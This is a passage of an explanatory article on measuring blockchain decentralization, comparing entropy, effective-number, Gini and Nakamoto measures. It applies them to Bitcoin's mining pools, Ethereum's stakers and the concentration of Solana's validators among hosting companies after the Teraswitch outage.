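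Because entropy is sensitive to small holders, it is also sensitive to errors in the data. *Measuring Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum using Multiple Metrics and Granularities* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) calculated entropy for each day of 2019. Bitcoin's was between 3.5 and 4 bits on a typical day, equivalent to 11 to 16 equal miners. On 14 January it reached 6.2 bits, or about 74 miners, because two blocks paid out to more than 80 and more than 90 addresses, and the calculation counted each address as a separate block producer. The Nakamoto coefficient was also affected, exceeding 35 on some days in early 2019.

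The case for entropy is stronger where no threshold exists, as with the exchanges, marketplaces and software developers that take up much of the study by Ju and colleagues. But they also use entropy to track consensus, where it could rise even as one holder approaches a majority.

### What an order-2 number guarantees

If the order-2 number is 4 or more, no single holder has a majority. A holder with more than half would have a squared share of more than 1/4. The other squared shares cannot be negative, so the HHI would also be more than 1/4, and the order-2 number, which is one divided by the HHI, would be less than 4.

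No other information about the system is needed, not even the number of holders. An effective number of order 1 cannot give the same assurance, however high it is, as the example of the million small holders shows.

*Mathematical constraints on a family of biodiversity measures* (Gress and Rosenberg, 2024) gives exact limits on every Hill number when the largest share is known. If that share is 51%, the order-2 number must lie between 2.0 and 3.84. It is 2.0 when one other holder has all the rest, and it approaches 3.84 when the rest is split among countless tiny holders. Taagepera had already worked out equivalent limits for political parties in 2007, as Hanretty (2025) points out in *The effective number of parties given the share of the largest component*.

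The guarantee works in only one direction. Three equal holders have an order-2 number of 3, yet none of them has a majority.

The proof extends to coalitions and to other thresholds. Suppose that k holders together have more than a share t. For a given total, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, so it must be more than k × (t/k)², or t²/k. The order-2 number is therefore less than k/t². Turned round, this gives a minimum for the Nakamoto coefficient:

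N(t) > t² × D₂.

When control takes a majority, the Nakamoto coefficient must be more than a quarter of the order-2 effective number. In the eight-holder example, the coefficient must be more than 1.4, so it is at least 2. Its true value is 3, so the lower bound is correct but rather weak.

The order-2 number gives an even weaker bound on the Nakamoto coefficient for blocking. Where a third of the votes can block, the coefficient must be more than a ninth of the order-2 number. If one holder has 34% and the rest is split among a great many tiny holders, the order-2 number is about 8.6, even though the largest holder can block the system alone. An order-2 number of at least 9 is needed to rule this out, compared with 4 to rule out a single holder with a majority.

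If the largest share is known, it is better for this purpose. A coalition of k holders can have at most k times the largest share, so the Nakamoto coefficient is more than t divided by that share. The order-infinity number is below 2 exactly when a single holder has a majority.

### Equal scores with different control

Trinity College Dublin's guide cites Taagepera and Matthew Shugart's observation that an effective number of 3.00 can come from 3 parties, or 4, or 23. Systems with the same effective number can differ in who has control. For example, three equal holders have an order-2 effective number of 3. So do nine holders if one has five ninths of the power (about 56%) and the other eight have one eighteenth each. The Nakamoto coefficient for a majority is 2 in the first system and 1 in the second.

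Political scientists have long complained that when one party has a majority of seats, small parties still raise the effective number even though they may have no influence over what passes. In *Constructing the number of parties*, Dunleavy and Boucek (2003) also find that some changes in the index reflect quirks of the formula rather than changes in party competition. They conclude that no perfect measure exists, but suggest averaging the order-2 number with one divided by the largest share. The average is 3 for the three equal holders and 2.4 for the nine. With a majority holder it is always below 3, because the order-2 number is below 4 and one divided by the largest share is below 2.

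A more radical remedy replaces each holder's share of the votes with its share of the power to decide. Kline does this for more than 300 elections in *How we count counts*, comparing the usual index with one based on the parties' potential to form coalitions. The Banzhaf index, a common measure of this potential, counts the coalitions that a holder can turn from losing to winning by joining. A holder with 51% of the votes decides every vote and has all the power, so the effective number is exactly 1 however many small holders there are.

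For the eight holders under majority rule, the power shares are about 35%, 18%, 15%, 9%, 9%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The largest holder's share of the power is greater than its 30% share of the votes, and the order-2 effective number drops from 5.6 to 5.0. This method accounts for both the threshold and every holder, but it treats all coalitions as equally likely, which is doubtful when some holders are allies and others are rivals.

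The two measures also disagree on real blockchains. Bitcoin and Ethereum both have a Nakamoto coefficient of 3 at their usual thresholds, but Ethereum's order-2 number is much higher. In the Hashrate Index snapshot, the squared shares of Bitcoin's three largest pools alone add up to 0.142, so its order-2 number is at most 7.1. It is at least 5.1, because no other pool is larger than the third. Applied to the stake shares that Jiang and colleagues report, the same reasoning puts Ethereum's between about 13 and 15.4.

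By the order-2 effective number, Ethereum is roughly two to three times as decentralized as Bitcoin. This number is more informative about overall concentration because it doesn't depend on the two systems' different thresholds. The Nakamoto coefficient of 3 is still more relevant to someone worried about a stoppage.

### Why the Gini coefficient is not a count

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the holders' shares are. It equals the average difference between the shares of two randomly chosen holders, where the same holder may be chosen twice, divided by twice the average share. For the eight holders it is 0.35.

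The Gini coefficient is zero for any number of equal holders, because every difference between their holdings is zero. As Ju and colleagues point out, this includes a system with a single owner, which therefore counts as perfectly equal. Jost's recipe fails at the first step because the index for D equal holders is the same whatever D is, so no formula can convert the Gini coefficient alone into an effective number.

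A lower Gini coefficient does not always mean that more miners would have to collude to compromise a blockchain, although Lin and colleagues write that it does. Merging the three smallest holders lowers the coefficient from 0.35 to 0.22, because the merged holder is closer in size to the others. But the merger leaves fewer independent holders and makes no coalition harder to form.

Another problem is that the Gini coefficient depends on the length of the period measured. In their measurements, Bitcoin's Gini coefficient was mostly between 0.45 and 0.60 over a single day, but reached almost 0.90 in some months when they used a full month of blocks. A longer period includes many small miners who find only a few blocks, which makes the population more unequal. The largest pools' shares hardly changed, and the Nakamoto coefficient was mostly 4 or 5 whichever period they used.

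People who hold nothing don't affect the order-2 number or the Nakamoto coefficient. In an example from Ovezik and colleagues, three people have holdings of 3, 2 and 1. Adding a fourth person who holds nothing raises the Gini coefficient from 0.22 to 0.42, but the order-2 number stays at 2.6.

The Gini coefficient is still useful for questions about fairness, such as how evenly a blockchain's coins are spread among their owners. Economists have long used it, so the spread of coins can be compared with the distribution of wealth in countries.

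### Choosing a measure

The Nakamoto coefficient, calculated at a system's actual threshold, is the right measure of how few entities could control or block it. The largest share, or one divided by it, shows how close a single holder is to doing so alone. The order-2 number is the best general summary of concentration among miners or validators because it uses all the shares but depends little on the smallest, which are often the least reliable data. The order-1 number is useful for tracking changes among smaller holders when the records are good and no threshold matters.

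A plain count of participants may have little to do with other measures of decentralization. Ovezik and colleagues calculated the common measures for several blockchains over time and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding shared causes behind related measurements. In the three proof-of-stake systems, all the measures moved together. In the three that used mining, the number of participants was either unrelated or inversely related to most of the other measures. They suggest that economies of scale may explain this, since new miners can join while the biggest operations pull further ahead.

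For consensus, Ovezik and colleagues recommend using the Nakamoto coefficient together with the HHI, with a threshold of one third instead of one half where a system needs two thirds of its participants to be honest. The two measures are useful together because each can reveal changes that the other does not. The merger of the three smallest holders lowered the order-2 number but left the Nakamoto coefficient at 3, so someone who watched only the coefficient would miss much of the concentration that can come before two holders gain control. If the second-largest holder instead gains a tenth of a percentage point from the third, the two largest gain control with 50.1% between them. The coefficient then drops from 3 to 2, while the order-2 number stays at about 5.6.

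In political science, Taagepera (2005) similarly writes in *Conservation of Balance in the Size of Parties* that the effective number needs a second measure to express imbalance, much as a mean needs a standard deviation. He proposes log(1/*s*) / log(*n*), where *s* is the largest share and *n* is the number of parties that win seats. This index is 1 when all the parties are equal and close to 0 when one has nearly all the seats. For the eight holders, it is 0.58. On a blockchain, the largest share itself is probably a better second measure, because it can be compared directly with the threshold for control.

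## How many independent parties stand behind the miners and validators?

The measures described so far all need a list of entities and their shares, which no blockchain provides. A blockchain records blocks, addresses and validators, and researchers must work out which of these belong to the same person or organisation. This step is called clustering, and mistakes in it affect every score.

### How researchers identify entities

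Mining pools mostly identify themselves. As b10c.me explains, a pool usually writes a short tag, such as "/F2Pool/", into the transaction that pays it for a block, and often reuses the same addresses for its rewards. A table of known tags and addresses is enough to identify the pool behind nearly all of Bitcoin's blocks.

Researchers have to make an assumption about who mined the unidentified blocks. *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (Gencer, Basu and colleagues, 2018) treats each one as the work of a different miner. *Measuring Miner Decentralization in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2022) makes that assumption only to get an upper limit on the effective number of miners. The choice affects some measures much more than others. In the Hashrate Index snapshot of 1,008 blocks up to early October 2026, 14 blocks are of unknown origin. If one miner found them all, Bitcoin's order-2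 effective number is 6.2 and its Gini coefficient is 0.57. If 14 miners found one each, the order-2 number is still 6.2, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.77.

Owners of coins rarely label their addresses, so researchers look at spending to infer which addresses belong to the same owner. When a Bitcoin payment draws on several addresses, one wallet probably controls them all, because each address needs its own key. Ovezik and colleagues call this the oldest and most widely used method. It fails when strangers combine their payments to hide who paid whom. On Ethereum, the most effective method links accounts through the deposit addresses that exchanges create for their customers. On Cardano, a proof-of-stake blockchain, researchers can group addresses that share the key for collecting staking rewards.

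Public records show some of the links between pools. Gencer and colleagues counted DwarfPool1 and DwarfPool2 as one pool because of their names, and they note that two large Ethereum pools, Ethpool and Ethermine, openly shared an administrator. BIT Mining bought the pool BTC.com, so Ovezik and colleagues credit BTC.com's later blocks to BIT Mining.

These methods can disagree. b10c.me groups BTC.com with AntPool because the two pools give their miners nearly identical work. Both assignments could be correct, since one company can own a pool while another decides what goes into its blocks. Grouping pools by who chooses the transactions is better for assessing censorship risk, while grouping them by ownership is more useful for assessing legal pressure on a pool's owner.

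### What merging does to each measure

Merging two entities can never raise the Nakamoto coefficient, because the smallest coalition that passed the threshold before the merger still passes it afterward with no more members. If the coalition contained neither entity, it is unchanged. If it contained one, it has more power with the same number of members. If it contained both, it has the same power with one fewer member.

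Merging m entities into one lowers the coefficient by at most m − 1, because replacing the merged entity with its m parts recreates the new coalition from the original entities and adds only m − 1 members. Mistakenly treating two pools as one therefore makes the coefficient wrong by at most one.

A merger never lowers the HHI, because two entities with shares a and b contribute a² + b² separately and (a + b)² together, which is larger by 2ab. The order-2 effective number therefore never rises after a merger.

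Merging holders can raise or lower the Gini coefficient. In the eight-holder example, merging the three smallest holders lowers it from 0.35 to 0.22. Merging the two largest instead, which gives one holder half of the power, raises it to 0.46.

### The Edinburgh study

Many published scores omit clustering. Ovezik and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed 20 studies that measured decentralization on real blockchains and reported in their summary that 14 did no clustering. They list only 13 in the text, so they seem to have counted one study twice because it measured both blocks and coins. They also assumed that studies that didn't mention clustering hadn't done any. Even so, most of these studies probably overestimated decentralization.

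They then tested how much such choices matter, using data from Bitcoin, Cardano, Ethereum, Litecoin (which uses mining) and Tezos (which uses staking). They treated Ethereum before and after its change to proof of stake as two systems, making six in all.

Merging the addresses of known owners raised the HHI of bitcoin ownership from 2016 onwards but made almost no difference before that. Ovezik and colleagues think this is probably because their sources had not labelled older activity. If so, a chart of the merged data could show concentration rising around 2016 partly because the labels improved.

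Cut-offs had an even larger effect. Bitcoin has many addresses with tiny balances, so researchers often analyse only the richest 100, 500 or 1,000 holders. Ovezik and colleagues compared how the Gini coefficient changed over time under each cut-off. The correlation between the trends for the top 100 and the top 1,000 was −0.17. Between the top 1,000 and all holders it was −0.93, so when inequality among the richest thousand rose, inequality among all holders usually fell. Excluding only holders with too little to pay a transaction fee gave nearly the same trend as including everyone, and Ovezik and colleagues recommend this cut-off for coins. They recommend no cut-off for block production, since anyone who produces a block is active by definition.

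The factor analysis from the previous section covered seven measures: the Gini coefficient, the HHI, entropy, the combined share of the top three, the Nakamoto coefficient, the same count with a one-third threshold, and the number of participants. A single factor accounted for all seven in the three staking systems, but the number of participants belonged to a second factor in the three mining systems.

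The underlying correlations do not fit this division neatly. The table shows how closely the number of participants followed two of the other measures from week to week. The HHI's sign is reversed, so a positive figure in either column means decentralization rose with participation.

| System | Method | Correlation with Nakamoto coefficient | Correlation with HHI, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardano | Staking | 0.90 | 0.92 |
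| Tezos | Staking | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| Ethereum, from September 2022 | Staking | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Litecoin | Mining | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Bitcoin | Mining | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Ethereum, until September 2022 | Mining | −0.05 | −0.38 |

Participation and decentralization clearly moved together in Cardano, and clearly did not in Bitcoin or in Ethereum's mining years. Tezos fits the pattern only loosely. In proof-of-stake Ethereum, participation had its strongest correlation, 0.98, with the Gini coefficient, which may be partly a result of the method. To calculate the Gini coefficient, Ovezik and colleagues counted everyone who had ever produced a block during the study as a participant, so each producer who was inactive in a given week added a zero and made the distribution look more unequal. Six systems are too few to show that staking causes the difference, and Ovezik and colleagues present that explanation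 as speculation. They found no consistent pattern for coin ownership.

Still, a rise in the number of Bitcoin miners or pools is not evidence that mining has become less concentrated.

### Bitcoin's mining pools

Gencer and colleagues tracked Bitcoin and Ethereum for ten months from July 2016, when both used mining, and counted each pool as one miner. On average, Bitcoin's four largest miners had more than 53% of its mining power, and Ethereum's three largest had 61%. Sixteen miners had 90% of Bitcoin's power, and eleven had 90% of Ethereum's. The researchers concluded that a committee of 20 members with equal votes could be more decentralized than either system while using far fewer resources.

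Bitcoin has become more concentrated since then. In the Hashrate Index snapshot, the four largest pools found 74% of the blocks, and the two largest, Foundry and AntPool, found 47.6%. According to b10c.me, concentration was lowest in May 2017, when the two largest pools had less than 30% between them.

Those figures rely on the names in the blocks, but several of the pools may not be independent. b10c, the pseudonymous researcher who runs b10c.me, tested this in *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024) by examining the work that pools send to their miners.

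A pool builds a template, a proposed block with its transactions already chosen. It sends miners about a dozen hashes, short codes calculated from the transactions, rather than the whole template. The first hash covers one transaction, the next covers two, then four, and so on. If two pools send identical hashes, they have chosen the same transactions in the same order.

b10c's similarity score gives half of the weight to the last hash, a quarter to the one before, and so on, roughly in line with the number of transactions each covers. Two pools that match on the first seven of ten hashes score only about 12%. Between June and September 2024, b10c recorded 690,000 sets of instructions from 24 pools and pool configurations, and compared the most recent ones every five minutes.

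As a baseline, b10c used two pools that probably ran standard, unmodified software, and they scored 1%. AntPool and Poolin scored 99%, and AntPool and BTC.com scored 98%. Binance Pool switched to the same templates during the study. Braiins and AntPool scored 32%, which is too high for chance but too low for simple copying. b10c suggests that they may have used separate but connected computers.

Shared mistakes are further evidence of a link between pools. In March 2025, AntPool and four smaller pools sent their miners instructions for blocks that tried to create more new coins than the rules allow. b10c's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* attributes this to a probable bug in AntPool's code. Independent pools would be unlikely to make the same unusual error at the same time.

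mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists eleven pools in the suspected group, including AntPool itself. Six of them appear in the Hashrate Index snapshot: AntPool, SecPool, Luxor, BTC.com, Braiins and Binance Pool. The table shows the effect of merging only the three with the best evidence of shared templates, and then all six.

| Pools counted as one | Share of the two largest entities | Nakamoto coefficient | Order-2 number | Gini coefficient |
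|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 3 | 6.2 | 0.57 |
| AntPool, BTC.com and Binance Pool | 49.5% | 3 | 5.9 | 0.53 |
| All six | 58.3% | 2 | 4.6 | 0.52 |

With all six pools merged, AntPool's group has 31.7% and Foundry has 26.6%. Their combined 58.3% over a week is too far above half to be explained by luck in finding blocks, so the coefficient is 2 if the group really is one entity. With only three pools merged, the combined share of the two largest entities is so close to half that a week of blocks is not enough to tell whether the coefficient is 2 or 3. Each merger lowers the Gini coefficient, which normally indicates greater equality, even though fewer entities control the mining.

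D-Central's figures for the month to June 2026 lead to the same conclusion. Counting the suspected group as one party gives it 30.5% of the blocks, lowers the coefficient from 3 to 2, and raises the HHI from 1,491 to about 2,030. On the US merger guidelines scale that D-Central uses, this moves Bitcoin mining from "unconcentrated" to moderately concentrated.

The case for a full merger is not conclusive. b10c wrote in 2024 that nobody had proved that a single entity was behind the pools, and some recent evidence suggests otherwise. In July 2026, F2Pool found two competing blocks at almost the same moment. *F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026) reports that Poolin, Ultimus, Binance Pool and BTC.com (now called CloverPool) switched from one block to the other after about seven seconds, but AntPool did not. When SpiderPool also found two competing blocks in August, AntPool's group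 again split between them. In *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853* (2026), b10c suspects that Poolin was getting its templates from a different computer than AntPool, though the two computers were probably connected.

The splits rule out the simplest explanation, that every pool in the group always passes on AntPool's work unchanged. They don't prove independence, because one organisation could run both computers. The four pools that switched together probably get their work from a common source, whoever runs it. The coefficient is better reported as "2 or 3, probably 2" than as either number alone.

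Grouping pools by who holds their rewards gives a different group. The Bitcoin newsletter TFTC reported that one custodian controlled the reward addresses of at least nine pools with 47% of the computing power. Rewards from F2Pool were spent together with AntPool's, yet b10c found no similarity between their templates, and F2Pool is known to build its own. A shared custodian could freeze or lose the income of all these pools, but custody does not let it choose their transactions. Counting F2Pool as part of AntPool's group because they share a custodian would assign 48% of the blocks in the snapshot to a single entity, far more than anyone is known to control.

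### Whether a pool is one entity

Miners can leave a pool, as they left GHash.io in 2014, so a count of pools may make Bitcoin look more centralized than it is.

Gencer and colleagues reject that argument. They write that miners passed 51% three times in Bitcoin's history and that the members did not disband the pool, even though the community widely regarded a majority as unacceptable. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum*, a summary of the same research, adds that when a pool's block enters the chain, its members have acted together, whatever they might have done otherwise. This is a good reason to count each pool as one entity in a historical record, but it doesn't show how the members would respond to a future attack.

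Their point about detection is stronger. Members have to notice that a pool is censoring transactions before they can leave over it, and most have no way to tell. As b10c's account of the hashes shows, a miner can do all of its work without seeing the list of transactions, so nothing in the instructions it receives reveals that the pool left one out.

Leaving a pool may also achieve little if the new pool uses the same templates. A miner who moved from AntPool to Poolin in the summer of 2024 would have kept mining almost the same blocks. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reports that many miners rarely, if ever, switch away from templates led by Bitmain, the equipment maker that owns AntPool.

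Members' right to leave a pool matters more when an attack is slow. Six blocks take about an hour, so an operator could reverse a recent payment before most members noticed, and the pool effectively acts as one party in that kind of attack. Open censorship lasting weeks would give members time to move, and b10c.me suggests that some of the large US mining companies in Foundry could mine on their own. Counting each pool as one party therefore understates the number of independent parties for slow, visible attacks, though nobody knows by how much.

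The dispute would matter less if miners chose their own transactions. Stratum V2, a newer protocol for communication between pools and miners, lets them do so. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* reports that seven organisations representing about 75% of Bitcoin's computing power had joined the protocol's working group by May 2026, but only Braiins and a small pool called DEMAND were using it in production by mid-2026. OCEAN, which had 2.9% of the blocks in the snapshot, also lets its miners choose their own transactions. Counting OCEAN's miners separately would not change Bitcoin's coefficient, because OCEAN is not in the smallest group of pools that holds a majority.

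### Ethereum's large stakers

Lido is Ethereum's largest staker by every count. When Fortune (2022) reported criticism of its size, it had 32% of the stake, just short of the third that could stop Ethereum from finalizing blocks. The research firm Four Pillars puts its share at 20.7% in June 2026. The amount staked through Lido rose from about 4.1 million to 8.6 million ether over those four years, but the total staked on Ethereum grew faster.

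Estimates for the exchanges vary much more. Coinbase reported that its validators held 11.4% of the stake in March 2025, according to Cointelegraph. ForkLog's *Lido's Share in Ethereum Staking Drops to 25%* gives Coinbase only 6.9% that July, with 8.3% for Binance and 19% for unidentified validators. In the 2026 shares from Jiang and colleagues, ether.fi is the third-largest staker with 5.2%, so Coinbase apparently has no more than that.

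Coinbase may have lost customers, but some of its validators are probably among those that outsiders cannot identify. If Lido has 22.3%, as Jiang and colleagues report, and Coinbase still has 11.4%, their combined 33.7% would make Ethereum's coefficient for blocking 2 instead of 3. If Lido has 20.7%, the two would fall just short of the blocking threshold.

Counting Lido's operators separately has a much larger effect in the other direction. Cointelegraph quotes Anthony Sassano, an Ethereum commentator, as saying that dozens of independent operators run Lido's validators. If there were 40 with equal amounts, each would have about 0.56% of Ethereum's stake. Jiang and colleagues attribute 55.3% to the ten largest entities, so the nine besides Lido have 33.0%. That is slightly less than a third, and adding one of Lido's operators would bring the total above a third.

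| How Lido is counted | Fewest entities that can block | Order-2 number |
|---|---|---|
| One entity | 3 | About 13 to 15 |
| 40 equal operators | 10 | About 35 to 61 |

The real operators differ in size, and some may also run validators for other customers. A careful count would treat all of an operator's validators as one party, which could bring the coefficient back below 10.

A mining pool's operator can act alone, because it chooses the next block and the members can respond only by leaving. Lido's operators run the validators and decide how they vote, so a sudden attack using Lido's stake would need many of them to cooperate. Someone who captured Lido itself would have to work more slowly, by steering deposits to compliant operators.

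An exchange that runs its own validators has no such division. Will Shannon, who is in charge of node operator mechanisms at Lido, argues in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance are a greater danger than a "distributed protocol". He has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is real. Coinbase spreads its validators over five countries and several cloud providers, which protects against some failures, but one company still decides what they all do.

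### Why equal power is hard to reach without identity checks

The difficulty of identifying owners also limits what a blockchain's designers can achieve. Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) ask in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* whether any system of rewards could lead participants to equal power when anyone can join anonymously. They define full decentralization as many independent participants with equal power. A participant's power includes any that others have delegated to it, so a pool's operator has the power of all its miners.

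Their answer depends on what they call a Sybil cost, the extra amount one person must pay to run several nodes, compared with what several people would pay to run one node each. A registration fee does not qualify, because the fee is the same whoever pays it.

Suppose a blockchain tried to reduce inequality by making rewards proportional to the square root of a node's power. A participant with 100 units of power in one node would have a weight of 10, but splitting them among 100 nodes would raise the total weight to 100. Without a Sybil cost, rich participants would split their holdings to avoid the rule. The designers could discourage splitting by cutting rewards as the number of nodes grows, but then small participants would earn more by combining into pools.

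Only rewards proportional to power give participants no reason either to merge or to split into several identities. But everyone's power then grows at the same average rate, so the rich stay ahead by the same factor unless chance changes the gap. Kwon and colleagues prove that, without a Sybil cost (an extra cost for running several identities), no other rule is more likely to reach equality than the best proportional one.

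The paper then calculates an upper limit on that chance. Suppose that a poor participant starts with one ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, and that nobody can gain more than a tenth of the richest one's starting power in a single step. The chance that the two ever become equal is then less than about 1 in 100,000. Actual gaps can be wider. In Slush, a Bitcoin pool, the largest miner had at least 16,000 times the median miner's computing power.

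With a suitable Sybil cost, power under the square-root rule would become equal with probability 1. A trusted organisation could create such a cost by checking everyone's identity, but the system would then depend on that organisation. Kwon and colleagues knew of no way to create the cost without a trusted organisation, and left the problem open.

The word "impossibility" in their title is too strong, since they prove only that the probability is low. Their standard is also much stricter than most users need. If 1,000 participants have 1,000 units each and a million others have one unit each, power is very unequal, but the 1,000 large participants have exactly half of it, so a majority takes 1,001 participants. The theorem explains why mining and staking remain unequal, but it doesn't imply that two or three entities must be able to control or block a blockchain.

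## What happens when separate validators share a host, a program or a country?

Validators with different owners can still fail together if they rely on the same hosting company, run the same program or fall under the same government. Each of these is a shared dependency, meaning that its failure or capture affects every validator that relies on it. A Nakamoto coefficient that counts validators, or even their owners, leaves out these dependencies.

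Solana, a proof-of-stake blockchain, had a Nakamoto coefficient of about 20 in the summer of 2026. Its 20 or so largest validators together held a third of the stake, enough to stop blocks from becoming final. On 12 August, a fault at one hosting company nearly had the same effect.

### The Teraswitch outage

Teraswitch rents servers to many Solana validators. Its data centres need a default route, an instruction that tells their equipment where to send traffic bound for the wider internet. Each site normally uses the route announced by its own edge routers, which connect it to the outside. IsDown's *Internet Outage Event at Multiple Sites* (2026) reproduces the company's account of what went wrong:

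1. A default route from the Miami site spread without the labels that show where a route comes from.
2. A router in Amsterdam that relays routes between sites passed it on to Europe and Asia.
3. Edge routers at twelve sites mistook the faulty route for their own and preferred it to the correct one.
4. They announced it to the core equipment inside each data centre, which rejected it as invalid.
5. With no valid default route left, the twelve sites lost contact with the internet and with one another.

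The sites were in London, Amsterdam, Dublin, Frankfurt, Singapore and Tokyo. Distance did not protect them because they all accepted routes from the same private network. According to Crypto Compass Daily's *Solana's Next Upgrade Won't Fix This* (2026), the fault began at 03:43 UTC. Engineers found the faulty route within ten minutes and disconnected Miami from that network. Service returned at 04:16. Teraswitch changed all its sites that day so that a bad route would no longer stop traffic, but it had not yet found the original defect.

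About 90 validators went offline. Solana Compass reports that 28.83% of all stake was not voting at the peak. Under the rules at the time, Solana would have stopped finalizing blocks if more than about 33.34% had been offline, 4.51 percentage points above the peak. It kept producing and finalizing blocks throughout.

Teraswitch accounted for most, but not all, of the missing stake. The Defiant's *Marinade Says 28.83% of Solana Stake Went Delinquent, Nearing Finality Halt* reports a finding by the staking pool Marinade that 94% of the 118.89 million SOL (Solana's coin) on Teraswitch's autonomous system went offline. An autonomous system is a block of internet addresses routed by one network operator. This one held 27.34% of all stake, so it contributed about 25.7 of the 28.83 percentage points. InfStones' *Solana Outage Exposes Data Center Concentration Risk* (2026) adds that another 14.1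 million SOL, about 3.2% of stake, went offline at the same time at Latitude.sh, Allnodes and two other companies.

InfStones gives no cause for those other failures. They may have been a coincidence, or some of these companies may depend on Teraswitch in a way their network addresses don't reveal. If they do, even a count by autonomous system would understate how much stake relied on Teraswitch. If all of Teraswitch's stake had failed along with the rest, about 30.6% would have been missing, which is still short of the threshold.

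Few validators had a working backup. InfStones, which sells hosting spread over several providers and so has a commercial interest in the subject, reports that only 3 of 74 measured validators recovered by switching to one. Another 59, with 80.2 million SOL between them, waited for the network to return. Switching is also risky because a backup that starts voting while the original is still running may cast conflicting votes.

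Validators also have little financial incentive to prepare, because those that go offline on Solana lose only the rewards they miss. Solana Compass puts the total loss at about 333 SOL, worth roughly $24,000 at the price in early September, which the validators shared with the people who had delegated coins to them.

### Counting hosts instead of validators

One can find how few hosting companies could block Solana by grouping its validators by host and calculating the coefficient in the usual way. *Báo cáo mạng validator Solana* (2026), from the validator tracker validators.solutions, lists 73 network operators on 15 November 2026. These were the five largest.

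| Hosting company | Share of stake | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Teraswitch | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Cherry Servers | 14.4% | 41.6% |
| Latitude.sh | 9.5% | 51.1% |
| OVH | 8.7% | 59.8% |
| Allnodes | 7.9% | 67.7% |

The coefficient for blocking is therefore 2 when counted by host, compared with about 20 when counted by validator. Teraswitch and any one of the other four hosts in the table would be enough to reach the blocking threshold. Without Teraswitch, all four of the others would be needed.

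Solana was due to adopt a new voting system, Alpenglow, on 21 October, so a threshold of one third may no longer apply. But two hosts would still be the fewest that could block the network at any threshold from 27.2% up to 41.6%.

The order-2 effective number of hosts is about 8. By the earlier bound, it would have to be at least 9 to guarantee that no single host held more than a third.

Earlier in the year, one host may have held that much stake. SONDA's *Solana Observatory for Network Decentralization Analysis* (2026) gives Solana a coefficient of 1 by network provider on 31 March, because Teraswitch had more than 33% of the stake. The same page gives an HHI of 1,425 for providers and labels it "competitive". That label comes from a scale for judging markets, where a firm with a third of the sales can't normally block the others from acting. If Teraswitch's share was that high, the August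 fault might have stopped finality had it happened in March.

Grouping by autonomous system gives similar results at the blocking threshold but not at higher ones. Cherry Servers has at least seven autonomous systems, the largest with 4.7% of stake, so counting each as a separate host understates the company's share.

| Share of stake | Fewest hosting companies | Fewest autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
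| Over one third | 2 | 2 |
| Over one half | 3 | 4 |
| Over two thirds | 5 | 8 |

Comparable figures for Ethereum are harder to find. Glassnode's *The Decentralization Spectrum* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service hosts about 20% of Ethereum's nodes, and InfStones cites Cambridge researchers who found that Amazon, Hetzner and OVH together host more than two thirds. Both figures are shares of nodes, and one node may serve thousands of validators while another serves none, so neither figure measures how much stake a host could disconnect.

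A similar routing failure on Ethereum did little harm because it affected so little stake. In February 2026, a software bug in a data centre's routers interrupted 5,572 validators run by one of Lido's operators (Launchnodes, 2026). At 32 ether each, they held less than half a percent of Ethereum's stake.

### Two assessments of Solana

The investment firm ARK Invest and the data company Glassnode published a comparison of Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana on 1 September 2026, using scores from July. Its technical appendix, *Appendix — Methodology And Scoring Reference* (2026), gives the thresholds used for the coefficients.

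| Blockchain | Nakamoto coefficient | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 3 | 51% of computing power |
| Ethereum | 3 | 33% of stake |
| Solana | 19 | 33% of stake |

Solana's Nakamoto coefficient is 19 when each validator is counted separately. Several operators run more than one, and ARK Invest and Glassnode estimate that counting by organisation would give a figure closer to 13–16, still far above Ethereum's 3. The comparison also depends on treating Lido as one entity, although about 37 operators run its validators.

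To compare the three chains, ARK Invest and Glassnode convert each coefficient to a common threshold of 50% by simple proportion. Ethereum's 3 becomes 3 × 0.50/0.33, or about 4.5. This method can underestimate the count when shares are unequal, because each entity added to the smallest coalition is no larger than the last. Ethereum's actual count is 7, based on the shares that Jiang and colleagues report. The adjustment is meant to be fair to Bitcoin, but it understates the coefficients of the other two chains.

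Half of the resulting score comes from entropy, and this half penalises Solana for having many small validators. The method sorts Solana's stake into 23 buckets, one of which combines all the smaller validators. That bucket must have over 60% of the stake, and the formula treats it as a single holder. Counting its hundreds of members separately would almost certainly raise the score. Solana still scores highest of the three for resistance to collusion, at 0.65, compared with 0.55 for Bitcoin and 0.49 for Ethereum.

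Infrastructure has a separate score, on which Solana comes last with 0.32, compared with 0.84 for Bitcoin and 0.71 for Ethereum. Half of this score concerns hosting, and Solana gets zero for that half because essentially all its machines are in data centres. The calculation distinguishes data centres from homes and from machines hidden behind the anonymity network Tor, but not one hosting company from another. Solana would therefore get the same zero whether Teraswitch hosted every validator or seventy companies had equal shares. The low score reflects a real weakness, but it could not have shown whether the exposure to Teraswitch was growing or shrinking.

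The appendix does not combine its scores into one index because the weights would be arbitrary, but Glassnode's own summary averages them and ranks Bitcoin first and Solana last. The average gives the collusion score, on which Solana leads, the same weight as the score for, say, the cost of storing old transactions, so it is of little use for working out who could stop the network.

EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) describes an October report on Solana by the asset manager Fidelity's technology research centre. The researchers found that roughly 20 validator identities together held more than one third of the stake in the third quarter, and noted that an identity is not necessarily a separate operator. They also found about 29% of stake on one autonomous system. The difference between 19 and 20 validators is too small to matter, and could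 come from the date or from using 33% instead of one third. The gap between 20 validators and 2 hosts does matter, and Fidelity's researchers reported data on both validators and hosting.

### Why Solana's limit on hosting did not help

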